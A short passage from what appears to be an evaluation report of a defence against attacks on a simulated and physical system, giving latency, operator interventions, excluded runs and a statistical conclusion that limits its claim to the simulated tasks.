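| **Latency per query** | Simulator pauses | Median 168 ms, 99th percentile 210 ms, with and without the defence |
| **Operator interventions** | None | Attacked: 9 undefended, 3 defended; all scored as failures |
| **Exclusions** | None | 2 pairs rerun after a camera fault; original results published |

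In simulation, the one-sided upper limit on how much the defence raises the failure rate without an attack is 1.8 percentage points, so the defence meets the 2-point margin. The physical trials confirm that it prevents failures under attack, but with 60 pairs, the increase without an attack could be as large as 10 points. The report should therefore claim that this increase is small for the simulated tasks only.
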